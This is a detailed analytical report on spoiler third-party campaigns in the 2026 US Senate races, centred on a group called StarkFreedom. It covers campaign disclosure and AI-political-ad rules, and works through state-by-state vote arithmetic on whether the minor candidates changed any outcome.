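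Rios had been preparing a lawsuit against the campaign, which gave her a motive to damage it. A week before publication, she told the Times she was retracting everything she had said. The newspaper used her interviews anyway because it had never agreed to withhold them and they matched its other reporting. The text messages do not depend on her account, so the evidence that Democratic officials discussed the project is stronger than the evidence of what Kurtz and Sullivan said to each other.

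Peltola's campaign and the Senate committee both denied recruiting candidates, and Sullivan maintained that he had entered the race on his own. Federal records show that a pro-Peltola super PAC paid a firm Kurtz co-owned about $87,000 in the fall, but the super PAC said it had never hired or paid Kurtz for any services. If a super PAC paid for work that a campaign had requested, that would be an illegal contribution, but the records do not establish that this happened.

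Disclosure rules are much less useful for identifying a recruited candidate than for tracing an ad. A recruiting conversation in a brew pub does not need a "paid for by" notice, and a campaign can report an aide's salary without saying what the aide did. Recruiting a spoiler is also generally legal. In June, Alaska's Supreme Court found no reason in state law or the U.S. Constitution to remove Sullivan from the ballot.

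In late October the Justice Department sued at Trump's request, asking a federal court to block certification of the result if votes for the second Sullivan cost the senator his seat. Election law experts told the Times that the case was doubtful, because states run their own elections and the suit challenged one that had not yet taken place. Even if some voters confused the two men, the claim would also have been hard to prove, because a ballot does not record which Dan Sullivan the voter meant to choose.

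Republicans had used Alaska's rules too. In 2024 the state party supported an effort to keep a Democrat on the House ballot against Peltola, although he was campaigning from a New York prison.

### Two campaigns from 2024

The Republican effort to help Cornel West in the 2024 presidential race also focused on getting him onto ballots. Slodysko and Merica found that People Over Party, a Virginia nonprofit, had worked for him in at least six states. In North Carolina it worked with two companies that regularly gathered signatures for Republicans. Paul Hamrick, the nonprofit's lawyer, denied being a Republican and would not say who was paying.

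That effort may have involved fraud. An Arizona woman said someone had forged her signature on a form that made her an elector for West. Hamrick contacted her husband afterward, but the article gives no evidence that he or People Over Party forged it. West had welcomed the help, saying he "just wanted to get on that ballot." Like Laplante, he could benefit from supporters who did not share his goals.

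Democrats mostly used advertising that year. A super PAC called Civic Truth Action spent about $1.5 million promoting the Libertarian Chase Oliver and $2.5 million promoting Randall Terry, the presidential nominee of Laplante's party, the Constitution Party. One flier urged Republicans who opposed abortion to vote for Terry. *Inside the Shadowy Dem Network Propping Up RFK*, published by the conservative Washington Free Beacon, attributes these figures to federal filings.

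Nearly all of Civic Truth Action's money came from Evidence for Impact, a nonprofit that had also given $19.2 million to the largest super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. The group's ads never mentioned Harris, but the filings are strong evidence that it wanted to help her. They do not show who funded the nonprofit.

### Rules on AI in political ads

Federal law does not generally require political advertisers to disclose that AI made their ads. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC in 2023 to write a rule on deceptive AI ads. The commission declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. The commission lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and could not adopt new rules without one. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory labels, but Congress has not enacted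 them.

The ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is narrow. One part bars candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a damaging way. Another bars anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. StarkFreedom was neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent, so the first part would not have applied even if the group had faked a speech by Sununu. Levy would have had the same difficulty using this law against Enough Promises Ohio. Copying a campaign's style can violate the ban only if the sponsor belongs to a rival campaign or is asking for donations.

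About 30 states have laws on AI in political ads. Most target deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. New Hampshire passed its law in 2024, months after Steven Kramer, a political consultant, sent voters robocalls that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A state jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges under older laws, though the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

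Under the New Hampshire law, a sponsor who knows or should know that a message contains a deceptive deepfake of a candidate may not distribute it without a label in the 90 days before an election. The label must say that AI generated or altered the message and that it shows speech or conduct that did not occur. StarkFreedom existed for only six weeks before the election, so all its campaign ads fell within the 90 days. The law would not require a label on an AI-generated narrator criticizing Sununu over the bailout, but it would require one on a fake recording of Sununu praising the banks. No known account describes a deceptive deepfake of a candidate in the group's ads.

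Texas has a still narrower law, which makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. An AI-written script calling Paxton a "mouthpiece for DC" would not break it. Michigan, another state on Day's list, goes further and requires a label on political ads whose images, audio or video come wholly or substantially from AI. That could cover an invented voter or an artificial crowd, but no StarkFreedom ads in Michigan have come to light.

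A sponsor could also argue that these laws do not apply to Senate races, because federal campaign law overrides some state rules for federal elections. Technology companies can set their own rules whether or not the state laws apply. Meta announced in 2023 that political advertisers would have to disclose realistic AI images of people who do not exist and fake footage of real people. StarkFreedom might have had to follow that policy even where state law did not require disclosure.

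The First Amendment limits what states can demand. The Supreme Court has held that false statements do not lose protection just because they are false, and it gives political speech the strongest protection. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Harris campaign ad. The judge thought California could fight deception in ways that restricted less speech, such as answering deceptive claims.

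Labels restrict speech less than bans do, and in *Citizens United* the Supreme Court upheld federal disclosure rules because they help voters judge a message by its source. But an AI label does not identify the source. A voter would learn that software generated the crowd in an ad, which may have no bearing on whether the ad's claim about Paxton is true. The study quoted by Straight Arrow found that such labels could make ads much less effective, so sponsors of accurate ads have some reason to object. The case for a label is much stronger when an ad shows a real candidate doing something he never did.

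### Whether a statement on a website is enough

The most important fact about StarkFreedom's ads was that their sponsor wanted Democrats to win, and voters would not have learned this from an AI label. Day said it on his website and to reporters, so anyone who saw the group's name on an ad could have found it in a minute. By contrast, a voter who looked up Our Heritage Matters before the election would have found only a few lines about patriotism.

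Most people do not research the sponsor of a post, though, and the Republicans whom Day most needed to persuade were unlikely to guess from the name StarkFreedom that the group hoped for a Democratic Senate. Day was not hiding his aim, since a website stated it, but the voters he persuaded may not have known it.

Thomas McMasters, an Ohio Libertarian whom Our Heritage Matters promoted for the House, said he had known nothing about the effort. He thought ads should state their purpose, and told CNN that if the group really wanted to help Kristina Knickerbocker, the Democrat who won the seat, it should have had to say so. By the same standard, Brown's ads in Texas should have said that their sponsor wanted Talarico to win.

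Other political ads leave out motives too. The pro-Israel group AIPAC supported House candidates in Illinois through committees with names like Elect Chicago Women, according to Axios' *Political dirty tricks upend midterm races across the country* (2026). But AIPAC wanted the candidates it promoted to win, while Day was asking people to vote for Brown in the hope of electing someone many of them would like even less than Paxton. For those voters, the ad left out the likely result of following its advice.

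Day could answer that adults who vote for a Libertarian already know he will probably lose. Some would also welcome the chance to punish Paxton, as Terese Bastarache wanted to punish Sununu in New Hampshire. Day could have tested whether voters understood and accepted the risk by showing the ad to a group of Republicans, with the sentence "we want Republicans to lose the Senate" added for half of them. If they did, support for Brown should have been similar in both halves. Much lower support among those who saw the added sentence would suggest that the ad worked partly because people did not know its purpose.

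A law requiring groups to state their motives would be hard to enforce. A donor might like Libertarians and also want Republicans to lose, and a sponsor who wanted to deceive voters could claim to admire the candidate. Courts would probably also object to such a requirement. Donors' names are easier to check and often reveal the aim, as the link between Civic Truth Action and Harris's largest super PAC did.

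Defenders of these tactics often say the other side started it. A spokesperson for Conservative Americans PAC, the group behind Lead Left, said Republicans were answering years of Democratic interference and "would be stupid not to take advantage" of a divided opposition. That may explain why a party would use the tactics, but not why voters should have to wait until after the primary to learn who is behind the ads. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, said such concealment creates "paranoia and uncertainty." Voters who know that some third-party ads secretly come from an opponent have reason to distrust the honest ones too.

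Edward Foley, an election law professor at Ohio State University, told Slodysko and Merica that spoiler campaigns are equally problematic whichever party runs them, and he blamed election laws that make spoilers possible. Redpath made a similar point in Ohio, where the legislature had banned ranked-choice voting. He argued that ranked ballots would give the parties less reason to play such tricks. Voters would still want to know who paid for the ads, but they could support Redpath without giving up their say between Brown and Husted.

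## Results in the targeted Senate races

Democrats won all eight Senate races on StarkFreedom's list. They kept New Hampshire, Michigan and Minnesota and took Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina from Republicans. Nationally they gained nine seats, their largest midterm gain since 1958, and will hold a 56–44 majority in January, according to The New Indian Express' *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats* (2026).

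Day got the outcome he wanted, but his candidates did little to bring it about. They could not have changed the winner in four of the eight states. Whether they could have in the other four depends on how close each race was, but those four seats alone could not have decided control of the Senate.

### Which races a third-party candidate could have decided

A third-party candidate is a spoiler only if the net number of votes he takes from the Republican, t × (r − d), exceeds the winner's margin, M. That is impossible when the Democrat wins more than half of all votes, because the Republican would still lose after receiving every third-party vote.

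The figures below for Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota come from an unofficial tally, The Green Papers' *2026 General Election 120th Senate Popular Vote and FEC Total Receipts*, as of November 12. The figures for New Hampshire and South Carolina come from partial counts. National news reports named the winners in Texas, Ohio and Kansas but did not give final margins.

| State | Winner | Margin | Third-party candidate | Candidate's share | Could the candidate have changed the result? |
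|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Chris Pappas (D) | About 22 points | Edmond Laplante (Constitution) | Below 4% | No |
| Iowa | Democrat | 55,871 votes, or 4.1 points | Libertarian nominee | 3.1% | No |
| South Carolina | Annie Andrews (D) | About 4 points | Kasie Whitener (Libertarian) | About 2% at most | No |
| Minnesota | Democrat | Not given | Not named | Not given | No, at any normal midterm turnout |
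| Michigan | Democrat | Not given | Constitution nominee | About 0.6% | Only if the margin was below 26,512 votes |
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown (D) | Not given | Bill Redpath (Libertarian) | Not given | Only in a very close race |
| Texas | James Talarico (D) | Not given | Ted Brown (Libertarian) | Not given | Only in a very close race |
| Kansas | Adam Hamilton (D) | Not given | Libertarian nominee | Not given | Only in a very close race |

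### New Hampshire

Chris Pappas beat John Sununu by a wide margin in New Hampshire, StarkFreedom's first target. *Chris Pappas secures Senate victory over John Sununu* (Levenson, 2026) reported that Pappas had 60.6% of the vote on election night and that the Associated Press called the race at 8:20 p.m., after Sununu conceded, with 20% of votes counted. Early counts had Sununu near 38%. If Pappas's 60.6% came from the first fifth of the vote, he would have lost his majority only by falling below about 47% in the rest.

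Laplante finished below 4%, according to *New Hampshire Will Not Gain Two New Political Parties Following 2026 Elections* (IPR Editorial Team, 2026). Even if all his supporters had voted for Sununu instead, they would have cut Sununu's deficit of about 22 points by less than four. If their preferences had matched those of the Constitution Party voters in Florida's 2000 ballot records, they would have cut it by less than one point.

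StarkFreedom's attacks on Sununu could also have hurt him without helping Laplante, but they cannot plausibly explain a defeat this large. In an electorate of 600,000, a 22-point lead is 132,000 votes, so the ads would have had to move 66,000 people from Sununu to Pappas to create it. If the group had split its promised budget evenly among the targeted races, it would have had less than $5 for each of those people. If the ads only persuaded Republicans to stay home, they would have had to persuade 132,000.

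The Constitution Party also fell short of the 4% it needed for recognition. Its next nominees will have to collect signatures again, and it will not get a separate presidential primary in 2028, a benefit of recognition noted in Winger's *Poll Suggests Constitution Party May Become Ballot-Qualified in New Hampshire* (2026). The Libertarian candidate for governor also received less than 4%.

The early count left between 1% and 2% for Laplante and all write-in candidates together, so he seems to have finished no higher than the 2% he had before the ads. Under Day's reading of the September Rasmussen poll, 4% had looked easy to reach. An October poll by Saint Anselm College had looked even better for Laplante, since 5% of respondents chose "other" and he was the only candidate on the ballot whom the poll did not name. His result suggests that few of Day's supporters followed Day's advice, or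 that the September poll overstated support for both men.

The Constitution Party has no earlier midterm result in New Hampshire for comparison, because this was the first midterm in which it appeared on the statewide ballot (Winger, 2026, *Constitution Party Petition Succeeds in New Hampshire*).

The major-party numbers differed much more than Laplante's between the Saint Anselm poll and the early count. The poll showed Pappas ahead by 50% to 43%, and his lead in the early count was about three times as large. A late shift or polling error of that size would far exceed any effect a minor candidate could have.

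### Iowa, South Carolina and Minnesota

Iowa has the most complete count of the eight races. The Democrat received 686,486 votes, the Republican 630,615 and the Libertarian 42,052. If every Libertarian voter had chosen the Republican, the Democrat would still have won by 13,819 votes. If Libertarian voters had preferred the Republican by 20 points, a more realistic assumption, removing the Libertarian would have reduced the Democrat's 55,871-vote margin by about 8,400.

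In South Carolina, Andrews led Darline Graham by 51% to 47% with 89% of the vote reported, according to The American Conservative's *Annie Andrews Wins SC Senate Race, Taking Lindsey Graham’s Former Seat*. That left about 2% for Whitener and all other candidates, including write-ins. Andrews had a majority, so Whitener was not a spoiler unless the remaining votes changed the totals substantially.

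South Carolina should have been an excellent place to test Day's idea, because many Republicans there were openly angry with their nominee. Graham had received the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in July, and then won the nomination with Trump's help. *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026) reported that supporters of the losing candidate, Representative Ralph Norman, urged conservatives to write in his name, and that his son endorsed Andrews.

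Those Republicans could protest without voting for Whitener, either by writing in Norman or by voting for Andrews, who invited them to join her in rejecting the Washington "swamp." Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier, yet Andrews won majorities even in some counties that normally vote heavily Republican. Differences in turnout may explain part of that swing, but many Republicans probably crossed over to her. Day's plan assumed that unhappy Republicans would be much easier to move to a third party than to a Democrat, which looks wrong in South Carolina.

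StarkFreedom's antiwar ads may have helped Andrews directly, because she was also campaigning to end the war in Iran and lower gas prices. Republicans persuaded by the ads could vote for her, a candidate with the same message and a real chance of winning.

Minnesota's Democrat received 1,520,908 votes. That is a majority unless more than 3.04 million people voted, and the state's midterm record is about 2.6 million. This holds regardless of the margin or which candidate StarkFreedom preferred.

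### Texas, Ohio, Kansas and Michigan

The other four races need certified margins to settle them. Until then, the formula can show how close each would have had to be.

In Michigan, the Constitution Party appears on the ballot as the U.S. Taxpayers Party. Its nominee received 26,512 votes, about 0.6% of the total if turnout was close to the 4.5 million of 2022. If those voters leaned Republican by 23 points, as Florida's Constitution Party voters did, the nominee would have changed the result only if the Democrat won by fewer than about 6,100 votes.

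Kansas elected a Democratic senator, Hamilton, for the first time in nearly a century. By noon the next day, the Associated Press (2026) had called that race but not the one for governor, where the Democrat led by 5,557 votes with an estimated 98% counted. Hamilton's lead was therefore probably larger. Kansas's Libertarian Senate candidate won about 3% in 2022, or roughly 30,000 votes. If a Libertarian had the same support in 2026, those voters would have had to favor the Republican over Hamilton by almost 19 points to account for even a 5,557-vote lead, whereas Florida's Libertarians had split evenly between the two parties.

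Ted Brown won about 2.4% when he ran for the Senate in Texas in 2024. If he did equally well in 2026 and his voters leaned Republican by 10 points, he took a net quarter of a point from Paxton. A 50-point lean would have taken only 1.2 points. StarkFreedom's ad in Texas urged people to vote for its candidate more clearly than its ads in other states did, so Brown's certified total will be more informative than most. A large increase over 2.4% would be consistent with Day's theory, though it would not show who caused the increase.

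Ohio's results are harder to interpret because spoiler campaigns there targeted both parties. Winger (2026) reported in *Party for Socialism & Liberation Polled More Votes for U.S. Senate* that Greg Levy, the socialist whom a group with Republican ties had promoted, received 94,509 votes. Redpath's share is less clear, but Winger (2026) reported in *Ohio Libertarian Party, for the Second Time, Passes the Vote Test* that the Libertarian candidate for governor had 3.3% with 89% of votes counted. Gary Johnson won 3.17% in Ohio in 2016, and the Libertarian in the 2024 Senate race won about 3.4%, so a share near 3% would have been ordinary for Redpath.

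If he also won 3.3% in an electorate the size of Ohio's in 2022, he received about 136,000 votes. If those voters leaned toward Husted by 10 points, he took a net 13,600 votes from Husted. Levy would have offset that if his voters leaned toward Sherrod Brown by a little over 14 points, which seems a low estimate for people who chose a socialist. Together, the two candidates may have narrowed Brown's victory.

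### Control of the Senate

StarkFreedom's candidates did not decide control of the Senate, even on assumptions far more generous than the evidence supports. Republicans needed six more seats for control, because the vice president's vote would have broken a 50–50 tie in their favor. If Republicans had won Texas, Ohio, Kansas and Michigan without third-party candidates in those races, Democrats would still have won the Senate 52 to 48. Adding Minnesota would have made it 51 to 49.

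Democrats won the Senate in 2026 with seats to spare, which few people expected when Day made his plan. NOTUS's *Democrats Need Third-Party Help to Win Senate Majority* (2026) argued before the election that Democrats would probably need minor candidates to draw off conservative votes, and named Talarico as someone who could benefit. Its model was 2006, when Democrats won Missouri, Montana and Virginia with less than 50% each and took the Senate.

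Day's choice of states was reasonable on the forecasts available. All but Minnesota of his eight states were among the 11 battlegrounds listed on Election Day in CBS News' *Live Senate election updates for 2026's high-stakes midterm races* (2026). But the closest races were elsewhere. At noon on November 4, the Democrat in Mississippi led by a few dozen votes, and Peltola led by 626 in Alaska with about a quarter of the vote still to count. StarkFreedom had announced no plans for either state, and Mississippi was not on CBS's list. A candidate with a few hundred votes could have decided a race as close as Mississippi's, but there was little reason in September to target the state.

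### Whether the group added any votes

The ads may have gained votes for some candidates even where they did not change the result. In Iowa, the Libertarian share rose from about 2.2% in the 2020 Senate race to 3.1%. But no StarkFreedom ads are known to have run in Iowa, and the Libertarian won 3.3% in Arkansas, which was not on Day's list. In Colorado, also not on the list, the Libertarian won 1.2% against several other minor candidates. Local conditions and the number of alternatives on the ballot can easily produce differences of a percentage point or two.

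StarkFreedom's candidates had so little money that its promised spending, if it happened, should have had a more visible effect than another attack on Sununu. According to The Green Papers, 13 Libertarian Senate nominees raised a combined $455,821, about $35,000 each, and the four Constitution Party nominees raised $65,287 in total. Split evenly, StarkFreedom's pledge would have come to $312,500 a state, about nine times what the average Libertarian raised and 19 times what the average Constitution Party nominee raised. Laplante's weak result could mean that the ads did not work, or that the group spent much less than this and few voters saw them.

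The campaign promoting Levy, the socialist candidate in Ohio, is a useful comparison because Enough Promises Ohio is known to have spent more than $1.58 million on it. Levy received 94,509 votes, more than the 72,610 that all four Constitution nominees received together. But his party's Senate nominee in Massachusetts received 59,104 votes with no known campaign of that kind. If turnout in both states was near its 2022 level, each candidate won a little over 2% of the vote. This suggests that the Ohio mailers added few votes, although Massachusetts is more liberal and its race was not a battleground, so left-wing voters there risked less by choosing a socialist.

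Even an unusually high vote share for Redpath or Ted Brown would not show what StarkFreedom achieved. Buckeye Freedom PAC and the Ohio Democratic Party also promoted Redpath, and a voter could have seen material from all three. Day also picked states where Republicans were already vulnerable and, as far as anyone knows, left no similar state or group of towns without ads for comparison. Forecasters would have considered Republican losses in those states possible without him.

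### What drove the vote

Democrats also took Republican seats in Maine, North Carolina, Mississippi and Alaska, all outside Day's plan, according to HeadTopics' *Democratic sweep of competitive Senate elections caps off national rebuke of GOP*. They had gained 42 House seats by the time Peltola won. A national trend was hurting Republicans, and a small group advertising in a few states cannot explain it.

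The war in Iran and high fuel prices are the most likely causes of Sununu's loss. CBS News' *Chris Pappas wins New Hampshire 2026 Senate election* (2026) described both as problems for Republican candidates and said Sununu's efforts to distance himself from Trump were not enough. He had run an ad complaining that Pappas made him sound like "President Trump's long-lost son." StarkFreedom attacked Sununu over a 2008 bank bailout, which most voters were probably not thinking about.

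Voters who spoke to reporters gave similar reasons. Matherly, Saari and colleagues (2026) reported in *Voters 'have simply had enough'* that Nicholas Duquet, a left-leaning independent in Antrim, New Hampshire, mentioned war and the housing market, and that many other Democratic voters complained about gas prices and the cost of living. The reporters interviewed people who happened to be at the polls, so the interviews cannot show how common each reason was. No known post-election survey asked supporters of Laplante, Whitener or Ted Brown whom they would otherwise have chosen.

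Day quickly took credit for Ayotte's defeat after the 2016 election. He is not known to have made a similar claim about 2026, and Laplante, Whitener and Brown are not known to have commented on whether StarkFreedom helped them.
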